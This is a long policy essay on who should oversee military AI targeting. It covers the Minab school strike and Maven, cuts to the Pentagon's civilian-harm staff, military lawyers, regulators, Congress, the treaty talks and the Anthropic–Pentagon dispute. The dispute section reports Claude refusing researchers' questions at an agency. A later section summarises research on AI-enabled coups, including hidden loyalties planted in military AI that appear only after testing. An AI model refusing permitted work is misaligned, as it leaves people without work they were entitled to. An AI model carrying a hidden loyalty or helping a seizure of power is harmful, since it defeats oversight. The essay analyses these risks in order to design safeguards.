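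The DoD Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed six or seven of the objectives (the review gives both figures), but it had completed none of them by the deadline. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials had long since acted as if he had made one. One command, for example, had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025.

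The centre lost many of its staff and its leaders. Before the cuts, it had employed 40 civilians and trained 212 people from military commands and other agencies, according to The Intercept (2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that several civilian-harm teams were cut by a combined total of roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command went from 10 specialists to 1.

The Army stopped paying for a database that would have given every command the same form for reporting an incident and one place to store the results. It was due to enter use on 1 October 2025 and had reached three of its five test releases. On the day the review came out, the top commander of the Iran campaign dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The database would have let staff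 compare those reports with the record of strikes, though it could not have verified them by itself.

The steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 and had not met again by September 2025. It was weak even while it was meeting. It took two years to say which offices were responsible for which actions, and it tracked progress with a tool in which those offices reported on themselves. Policy officials refused to let the inspector general's staff observe a meeting or use the tool.

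The inspector general concluded that the department may fail to comply with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the department had appointed the senior official required by law and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff also said the department was meeting its legal duties. The inspector general rejected these answers and left the review's two recommendations open. In Congress, Representative Adam Smith went further and told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

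Critics also have doubts about the inspector general. President Trump's administration dismissed the previous one, and Just Security notes concerns about the successor's earlier ties to the administration. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. However, the review is unfavourable to the department, and its main findings are about facts an outsider could check, such as whether a committee met. Its fieldwork ended in September 2025, five months before the attack on Minab.

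### What is known about Minab

The building in Minab was a working school. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168.

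American forces almost certainly carried out the attack, although the government has not accepted responsibility. Within days, military investigators thought U.S. forces were likely responsible, according to two unnamed officials cited in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had known within hours. By June the United States had publicly said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars.

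The best-supported explanation is that the site's entry in the targeting database was out of date. The same officials said the entry still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council also criticised the failure to update the entry, and concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). This is what one would expect if the planners had misidentified the building.

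The school had already been misclassified when staff loaded it into Maven with the other possible targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. According to the officials, some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected that. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

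On this account, the error did not originate with AI, but AI may have passed it on and made people less likely to look for it. Even this claim relies on unnamed officials, and nobody has published what Maven showed the planners. A full strike record would resolve much of the uncertainty, including whether the screen showed the date of the last check on the site. If the date was missing, the design needs changing, but if it was there and six people clicked past it, the problem lies in how the command reviews targets.

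Staffing may also have contributed. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, and said the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian (The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). No court has tested this finding, and the US government rejects it. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. If so, an old database cannot be the whole explanation, but the claim needs confirmation. The mission found no evidence of military use of the school, though an Iranian-American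 journalist said in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that the regime was using civilians as shields.

### Who investigated Minab

| Inquiry | Who started it | Who carried it out | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command's investigation | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of the command that made the strike | A general from outside the command | Pentagon officials |
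| UN fact-finding mission | UN Human Rights Council | Independent experts | Anyone, since September 2026 |
| Airwars assessment | Airwars | Its own researchers | Anyone |

The Pentagon's inquiry therefore has the best access to evidence, but outsiders cannot read it, and the UN mission could not compel the Pentagon to hand over a log. Bringing in a general from outside Central Command was a sensible precaution because he had not planned the strike, but Cooper, who led the campaign, ordered the investigation. The Pentagon has since moved the inquiry to a higher level, according to The Business Times, but has published no findings.

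The damage assessment may also be incomplete. According to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), CNN reported in July that the military had finished two phases of the assessment but nobody had authorised the third. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* also carried CNN's report of a delay.

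Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon says publicly that the investigation is ongoing. In October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and it does not seem to have come out by early December. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could put off the deadline. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

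### The Israeli Military Advocate General

In Israel, the Military Advocate General heads the army's legal corps, whose lawyers advise commanders on operations, including which targets they may attack. The same officer decides whether to open a criminal investigation into a strike and whether to charge anyone.

This double role causes little trouble when a soldier shoots a prisoner against orders, since no lawyer approved the act. It is a bigger problem when a strike followed approved policy. Suppose the Advocate General's lawyers have advised that officers may rely on a targeting program after a brief check, and the program marks the wrong man. Criminal investigators would have to determine whether that advice was lawful, but the head of the office that gave it would decide whether to open the investigation. That person could decide wrongly even in good faith, because people tend to find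 their own advice reasonable.

The Israeli government set up the Turkel Commission, under the retired Supreme Court judge Jacob Turkel, after Israeli commandos killed activists aboard a ship bound for Gaza in May 2010. In its second report, in February 2013, the commission concluded that Israel's system for investigating suspected violations of the law of war broadly met international standards, but it also made 18 recommendations.

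The commission wanted to strengthen the Advocate General's independence from the army's commanders through a fixed term and a more professional appointment process, and to give the chief military prosecutor a stronger position. It also wanted the Attorney General, a civilian, to supervise the Advocate General's work and hear appeals against decisions not to investigate. It did not propose splitting the office in two. There is a case for keeping the roles together, because lawyers who advise on operations understand them, and an adviser who can also prosecute is harder for a commander to ignore. Civilian supervision addresses the conflict between the roles only if the Attorney General has the staff and the will to overrule the army's lawyers on military matters.

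The commission also recommended that a separate fact-finding team, with expertise in military operations, law and investigation, gather the evidence for the first decision. The Advocate General had often relied on operational debriefings, which units hold to learn from what happened. These are confidential, and the people who run them are not looking for crimes. The army set up a fact-finding team in 2014, during that summer's war in Gaza, and a government team under Joseph Ciechanover worked out in 2015 how to carry out the commission's recommendations more generally.

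In 2016 B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, announced that it would stop referring complaints to the military system, which it accused of covering up violations. It pointed out that the 2014 war had so far led to charges against only three soldiers, in a looting case. The army answered that it had examined the incidents and that civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a crime. The legal point is correct, but outsiders could not test the army's answer because they were not allowed to see the evidence.

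The fact-finding team can work quickly. After Israeli drones killed seven workers of the aid group World Central Kitchen in April 2024, the army published its main findings within days and dismissed two officers. The victims included citizens of several allied countries, whose governments were demanding answers. The Advocate General still both advises on operations and decides whom to prosecute.

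## Choosing whom the overseers answer to

The admiral who led the campaign against Iran ordered the first American investigation of the Minab strike. In Israel, the head of the military lawyers decides whether to prosecute officers who followed those lawyers' advice. An honest person in either position may still reach the right answer, but a better design would not depend on their honesty. Whoever sets up a review has to decide who can give the overseers orders, evaluate them and dismiss them. Those powers could belong to the commander under review, a separate authority within the armed forces, or an outside body such as a legislature. The company that supplied the AI can also act as a check. Overseers usually know less about a strike the further they are from the commander, so it is hard to find someone who is both fully informed and fully independent.

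### Inside the command

An overseer on the commander's staff has the best access to the facts. She can hear the drone crew describe what they see and ask an analyst why yesterday's video is missing from the file. She can also raise a doubt early, while it is still easy to move a strike from noon to 3 a.m. Commanders are more likely to listen to an overseer they know, especially if her earlier warnings proved correct.

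The drawback is that the commander an overseer checks also influences her career, which can affect her judgement even if she is brave. Suppose she doubts four strikes in a week but believes the staff will stop listening if she objects more than once. She objects only to the worst one, and the other three go ahead with no record of her doubts. She may sincerely think she is saving her influence for the case that matters most. If she had to write down every doubt and send a copy to an office elsewhere, an inspector could at least find her doubts about the other three.

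A country that lends aircraft to a coalition may post a "red card holder" in the coalition's headquarters, an officer who can refuse missions on the country's behalf and who answers to his own government rather than to the headquarters' commander. The Netherlands had one in June 2015, when Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than planners expected, and at least 70 civilians died. A Dutch commission under the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American information. The red card holder's veto and separate reporting line were of limited use without separate intelligence about who lived near the factory.

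### Military lawyers

American military lawyers work inside a command but also have a separate professional line to senior lawyers outside it. A commander's legal adviser may directly contact the senior lawyer of the command above. Each service's Judge Advocate General, its top uniformed lawyer, helps decide where its lawyers serve next. Federal law also forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with military lawyers' independent legal advice to commanders. At its best, this arrangement lets a junior lawyer who thinks a strike is unlawful phone a senior lawyer whom the task force commander cannot punish. The separation is only partial, though, because commanders often help write their own lawyers' evaluations.

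A separate reporting line also does not protect overseers from the person at the top of it. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominations for both posts and for the Navy's, which an acting head was filling. He told reporters that he did not want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Part of his case is reasonable, since an elected government may want to choose its senior advisers, and a lawyer who forbids what the law permits can get soldiers killed. But Hegseth did not publicly identify any mistaken advice from the dismissed officers, so other lawyers could only guess which opinions would put their careers at risk.

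Later that year US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which covers the region, had objected on legal grounds before the attacks began. Its sources said that more senior officials, including Justice Department lawyers, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. If NBC's sources are right, the objection went up a separate reporting line, but the officials at the top of that line wanted the operation to go ahead.

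The dismissals may also have led lawyers to withhold objections, which would leave no record. A separate reporting line does not ensure honest reports either, since Soviet political officers had one to the Communist Party and did not always report honestly. A separate line helps most if the overseer can also take an objection to someone outside the government, such as a legislative committee with security clearances.

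### Britain's Military Aviation Authority

Britain went further than a separate reporting line and created a separate regulator, after a crash unrelated to AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published his *Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

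Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, had studied the Nimrod's safety a few years earlier and missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the study as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Inside the ministry, the leader of the Nimrod project team was responsible for both the aircraft's safety and its cost, during years of pressure to save money.

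Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the ministry opened the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies aircraft designs, and audits the units and companies that fly and maintain the aircraft. It can restrict or withdraw its approvals, but it does not command missions. A senior officer in the operating service, the duty holder, remains personally accountable for the risk to life from their aircraft. This division answers much of the objection from unity of command, because the regulator sets the condition an aircraft must be in but leaves the commander to decide where to send it.

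A similar authority for targeting software could approve each version, inspect how units use it and suspend a version that misidentifies farm vehicles as rocket launchers. The ministry has not set up such an authority for AI in general and still relies on in-house Responsible AI Senior Officers.

The aviation model would lose some of its strength if applied to military AI. An aircraft crash kills members of the air force, so pilots and generals want to hear about faults. Civilians killed by a strike abroad have few advocates inside the force. Crashes are also hard to overlook, whereas a strike that destroyed a flour warehouse can stay in the records for years as a strike on a rocket store. The aviation authority is also partly inside the system it regulates, since it belongs to the Ministry of Defence and many of its staff are serving officers who may later work for people they audited.

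### Legislatures and their auditors

A legislature is the most powerful overseer outside the armed forces because it can change the law, withhold money and question ministers in public. Its auditors can spend months on one subject, as the Government Accountability Office did for its October 2026 report on military AI. Neither legislators nor auditors depend on generals for promotion. But a legislature rarely learns of a strike before it happens, and the department it oversees controls most of the secret evidence.

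Germany reduces the problem of access with a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces, whom its parliament elects for five years. The commissioner can visit any unit unannounced and ask for its files, and any soldier may write to the office without going through a superior. The defence minister can withhold information only for compelling reasons of secrecy. But the commissioner cannot give orders, and the post exists mainly to protect soldiers' rights. An office with the same access, staffed by people who understand targeting software, would be a useful model for overseeing military AI.

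The US Congress has been trying to write rules for military AI into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require that people can supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee's draft would not. Most of the text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

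The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The bill would set up a programme to record and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The Senate committee also wants a repository of incidents, so this idea may have the best chance of surviving negotiations between the chambers. The records would give auditors a starting point, although auditors would still rely on units to report their own failures.

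Neither version had become law by mid-November. In July a vote to begin debate in the Senate failed by 50 to 46, because Democrats objected to the president's military actions against Iran and to the level of spending. The AI provisions stalled with the rest of the bill, though the dispute was not about them. Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain and reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. If the outgoing Congress doesn't finish the bill by early January, both drafts lapse and the new Congress must start again.

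Some of the proposed tools are milder. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) interprets the House and Senate versions of the bill partly as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate version contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Travel restrictions are a small penalty, but Congress can impose them without cancelling a weapon that troops need. A committee could also use them to obtain an overdue strike investigation.

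### The treaty talks in Geneva

An international body would be more independent of any one army than a national parliament is. States are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but the talks have not yet produced rules for an international body to enforce.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. States settled for the government experts'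 two-year mandate, which includes recommending whether the instrument should be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports. The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in October. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in the 1990s, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

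Even a binding protocol would not create an overseer by itself, because the convention has no inspectors. States would have to add them, or a scheme such as the sealed records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. A treaty about autonomous weapons would also probably leave out decision-support systems like Maven, where a person formally approves the target. For at least the next few years, someone designing a review of strikes should not count on an international body to carry it out.

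### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The company that supplies an AI model often knows its faults better than any outside reviewer, and military commanders don't write the performance reviews of the company's staff. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier should also be able to limit how the military uses its product.

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading AI models to deploy one on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let anyone use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without these restrictions. When Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.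 The campaign against Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of the Maven system. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that AI could combine scattered data, which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If so, a promise to use Claude only within the law would not prevent mass surveillance.

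The Pentagon argued that the law sets the limits on military force and that a private company should not add its own. It also feared that soldiers could die if a model refused a task during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government gave the court evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

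The Pentagon's objection to refusals in the middle of an operation is strong, because a commander cannot plan around a limit he discovers in combat. The objection is weaker when both sides can read the restriction in advance, since the department can then choose another model for that task. Anthropic's position is weak on legitimacy, because neither voters nor its customers had a part in choosing the two red lines, and another company could choose worse ones.

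Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. One of the laws concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and does not cover a supplier enforcing its contract. The judge also found "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026).

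On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation, two to one. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude met that definition. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

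Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, for now, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under one law, while a permanent injunction blocks it from using the other.

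### OpenAI's terms and the limits of a supplier's check

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The terms OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in March against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The models run only in the cloud, so troops can't install them on a drone, and OpenAI keeps control of its safety software.

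The clause on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's red line, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if the department later relaxes them. That could matter once the new directive appears, but if the contract preserves the 2023 rules, it presumably also preserves their exemptions and waiver. The technical limits may be more useful than the legal wording, because OpenAI can more easily check where its models run than whether a distant commander exercised enough judgement.

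A supplier's restrictions also do little to prevent errors within a permitted use. Claude reportedly proposed targets for the Iran campaign, which would breach neither of Anthropic's red lines if people approved the strikes. To prevent an attack like the one on the Minab school, a supplier would have to check the information behind individual targets. Palantir has rejected that responsibility, and few commanders would want a company's employees to approve targets.

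Suppliers also have a financial reason to stay quiet, since objecting may lose them the contract and silence may help them win the next one. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can exclude them over any safeguard it dislikes. The danger is greater if reviewers rely on the supplier to tell them about a model's failures. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report failures to reviewers and protect it when it does.

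### Dividing control over AI forces

The overseers discussed so far check particular systems and strikes, so they would be of little help if the person at the top of the chain of command used AI forces to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines that danger. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. Some of those people may refuse, desert or warn others. A leader who replaced them with machines that obeyed only him would no longer need their consent.

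Forethought illustrates this with robots that a military buys in a hurry during a crisis. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. Alternatively, someone at the company developing the AI could give it a hidden loyalty that appears only after the robots have passed their tests and entered service.

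Two of the proposed safeguards concern the structure of the forces: no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and governments should buy military AI from several suppliers. How well either works depends on how much force a coup would need. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

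Suppose a country has 1,000 armed robots, and 300 would be enough to take the capital. If ten commanders control 100 each, at least three of them would have to conspire. But a minister who can give orders to all ten still controls all 1,000, so the minister's power has to be limited too. One way is to require several officials to authorise certain orders, such as any deployment of more than 100 armed robots inside the country. One of those officials should be someone the head of government cannot dismiss.

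American nuclear forces show why it matters who is at the top of the chain of command. Two officers must act together to launch a missile from its control centre, but the president alone can give the order. The two-person rule protects against a rogue officer but does nothing to restrain a president.

The number of suppliers matters in the same way. If one company's software runs all 1,000 robots, a hidden loyalty in it could compromise them all. With three suppliers of equal size, it could still compromise about 333, which is more than the plotters need. Five suppliers would reduce the figure to 200, but there would be five systems to test. These figures assume that the companies use different underlying models, because a shared model could carry the same hidden loyalty into all of their products.

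Buying from several companies protects a government from one disloyal supplier, but as the Anthropic dispute showed, it also makes it easier to replace a supplier that objects for good reasons. A government that wanted to guard against both problems could buy from several companies and put the same minimum restrictions in every contract, so that it could not avoid them by switching companies.

A requirement for several signatures conflicts with unity of command, and in a war it could delay the country's defence if one official is dead or out of reach. Limiting the requirement to large deployments at home would reduce this problem. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some would be hard for one person to remove. Its scenarios, published in 2025, assume AI far more capable than the systems of that time.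 The structural rules are still worth considering early, because it is easier to divide control over a force before anyone commands all of it.

### The new Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring development and use together. Hegseth said the new approach would fuse procurement with operations, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The commander will be a four-star officer, the highest rank now in use. In mid-2026 Hegseth had already put the development, purchase, fielding and upkeep of uncrewed and autonomous systems under one office, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). That office also took over the counter-drone task force that receives officials' written refusals.

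Review is less settled. Under the present rules, the test director, the General Counsel and the senior officials who approve autonomous weapons would remain outside the command. But all of them except the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs are civilian appointees under Hegseth, and the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is preparing the command, also report directly to him. The Senate's proposal on operational tests would weaken the separation further. The project's memorandum of 30 November sets dates for new career fields, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but none of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns independent review. According to the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. Congress would then lose its best opportunity to make separate review a condition of the command's existence.

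One serious argument for combining development and use is that an engineer who works beside a drone crew can see a failure in the morning and correct it by evening, a lesson the Pentagon draws from Ukraine. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme has also combined design, operation and safety oversight since the 1950s, and its reactors have an excellent safety record. But its director serves an eight-year term and answers to the Department of Energy as well as the Navy. This gives the director time to insist on slow, expensive precautions and some protection from a superior who wants quicker results.

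The Autonomous Warfare Command is closer to the Nimrod team, whose leader had to both deliver the aircraft on budget and judge whether it was safe. Suppliers may also gain influence over the command. Hegseth has asked Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey of Anduril, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, to lead a study of future military needs with the politician Newt Gingrich. Without limiting how closely engineers and operators work together, Congress could have people outside the command approve test plans, keep the incident records and decide when to suspend a system.

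### Comparing the positions

| Whom the overseer answers to | Independence | Knowledge | Speed | Openness to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander under review | Low | High on the individual strike | Minutes | High, because the commander influences careers |
| A separate legal line in the forces | Medium | High on law, but others supply the facts | Minutes to days | Mainly from the top of the department |
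| A regulator in the ministry | Fairly high | High on systems, low on individual strikes | Weeks to years | From ministers and through the budget |
| A legislature | High | Limited by secrecy and staff | Months to years | From party politics |
| A treaty body | High, if states create one | Low without inspection rights | Probably years | From states that can block decisions |
| The supplier's own management | High towards commanders, low towards the customer | High on the model, low on its use | Immediate if built in, otherwise slow | High, through contracts |

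No position does well in every column, so the choice should depend on when the review happens. A regulator suits the period before fielding, when months are available and technical knowledge matters most. For a strike, the overseer should sit in the command's headquarters but answer to an office elsewhere, which also writes her evaluation and chooses her next post. Investigations afterwards should go to a body that answers to neither the commander nor the minister who set the policy, which in most countries means one that reports to the legislature.

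The overseers should not all report to the same person. If the regulator, the lawyers and the investigators all depend on one defence secretary, a single decision can make all three checks fail. At least one senior overseer needs a fixed term and the right to report directly to the legislature.

A rule on dismissals also needs a remedy. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. A stronger law would keep the overseer in post, with full access to files, until the notice period ended.

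## What independent oversight costs

An overseer who reports to an office outside the command needs time and staff to read files, and she needs access to secrets. Her objections can annoy commanders, blur who is responsible for a strike and let real targets escape. Some of these problems are smaller than critics of oversight suggest, but review takes too long to be done before certain attacks.

### Time and people

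Suppose operators propose 200 targets a day and an overseer spends 30 minutes on each. That takes 100 hours, or 12.5 overseers working eight hours each. Overseers also need days off, leave and training, so a force has to employ about 1.6 people for every post it fills seven days a week. One review of every target therefore takes 20 people, and two independent reviews take 40. +972 Magazine's sources described reviews of 20 seconds a name for Lavender. At that rate, one person could review all 200 targets in just over an hour.

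Thirty minutes is an assumption, but it is about long enough to look at recent images, check the date of each source and search the internet. That might have been enough to identify the school in Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school.

The actual workload in the campaign against Iran was about 340 targets a day, based on the Washington Institute's total of more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven can handle far more. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the system, told GZERO Media (2026) that its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models, and that the ability to cross-check them is eroding.

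| Targets a day | Hours at 30 minutes each | Staff for one review | Staff for two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 340 (average in Iran) | 170 | 34 | 68 |
| 500 (a busy day in the third week) | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| 5,000 (Maven's reported capacity) | 2,500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The figures in the Iran rows are somewhat low, because overseers would also read proposals that never led to a strike. Even so, money is not the obstacle. If an overseer costs $200,000 a year in pay and support, 40 overseers cost $8 million a year. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts the price of one Tomahawk missile at around $3.5 million.

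Delay is a bigger problem, because target files arrive unevenly. With 12.5 overseers spread over three shifts, about four are on duty at any time, and together they review eight files an hour. If 50 files arrive at once, the last one waits about six hours. A force needs either spare overseers for such peaks or a rule about which files to review first.

Overseers can also vary the time they spend on each file. If they gave 10 minutes to each of 120 isolated military sites, 30 minutes to each of 60 others and two hours to each of the 20 in or near towns, the whole list would take 90 hours. But sites could be sorted wrongly. The Minab school, for example, would have been given 10 minutes as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Overseers should therefore also consider the age of the evidence, and give two hours to any site that nobody has re-examined for, say, a year.

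### Scarce experts

People who can read a blurred overhead image, know the law and understand how the software fails are hard to find, and operators want them too. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. Every analyst who becomes an overseer adds to the shortage of analysts. Recent cuts to the Pentagon's test and policy offices make independent oversight even harder to staff.

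AI could free some of the staff that oversight needs. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. CSIS reports that in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but if the saving is anywhere near that size, the force can spare 40 people to check the results. A Central Command spokesman told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on verification.

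Tech Brew reports that, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in US military tests, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The people verifying its output would therefore have had a lot to check, though the system has probably improved since then.

Hiring cheaper overseers saves money but can make oversight ineffective. An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes to satisfy Pentagon rules on foreign access. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often approved changes they did not understand.

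The Pentagon did have people with some of the right skills. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that around 200 staff once worked on preventing and investigating civilian harm. By the arithmetic above, Central Command's former team of ten could have spent half an hour on each of about 100 targets a day, and the one specialist who remained could have reviewed about ten. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that the team was also absent from the review of Minab because the command had chosen not to involve it in planning. Rehiring the other nine would not by itself have given the team the file to review.

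### Secrets, friction and responsibility

Every overseer who can open raw intelligence is another person who might leak it. If the source is an informer in an enemy headquarters, a leak could kill him. Armed forces already accept this risk when they want outside help. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir employees with high-level clearances work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep Maven running. CSIS estimates from Palantir's growth claims that roughly 80,000 people now use the system, so 40 overseers would increase that number by 0.05%. Most of those users presumably cannot see the most sensitive sources, and most overseers don't need to either. They can read what an informer reported, when, and how reliable he has been, without learning his name. A few overseers with the highest clearance can handle cases where that is not enough.

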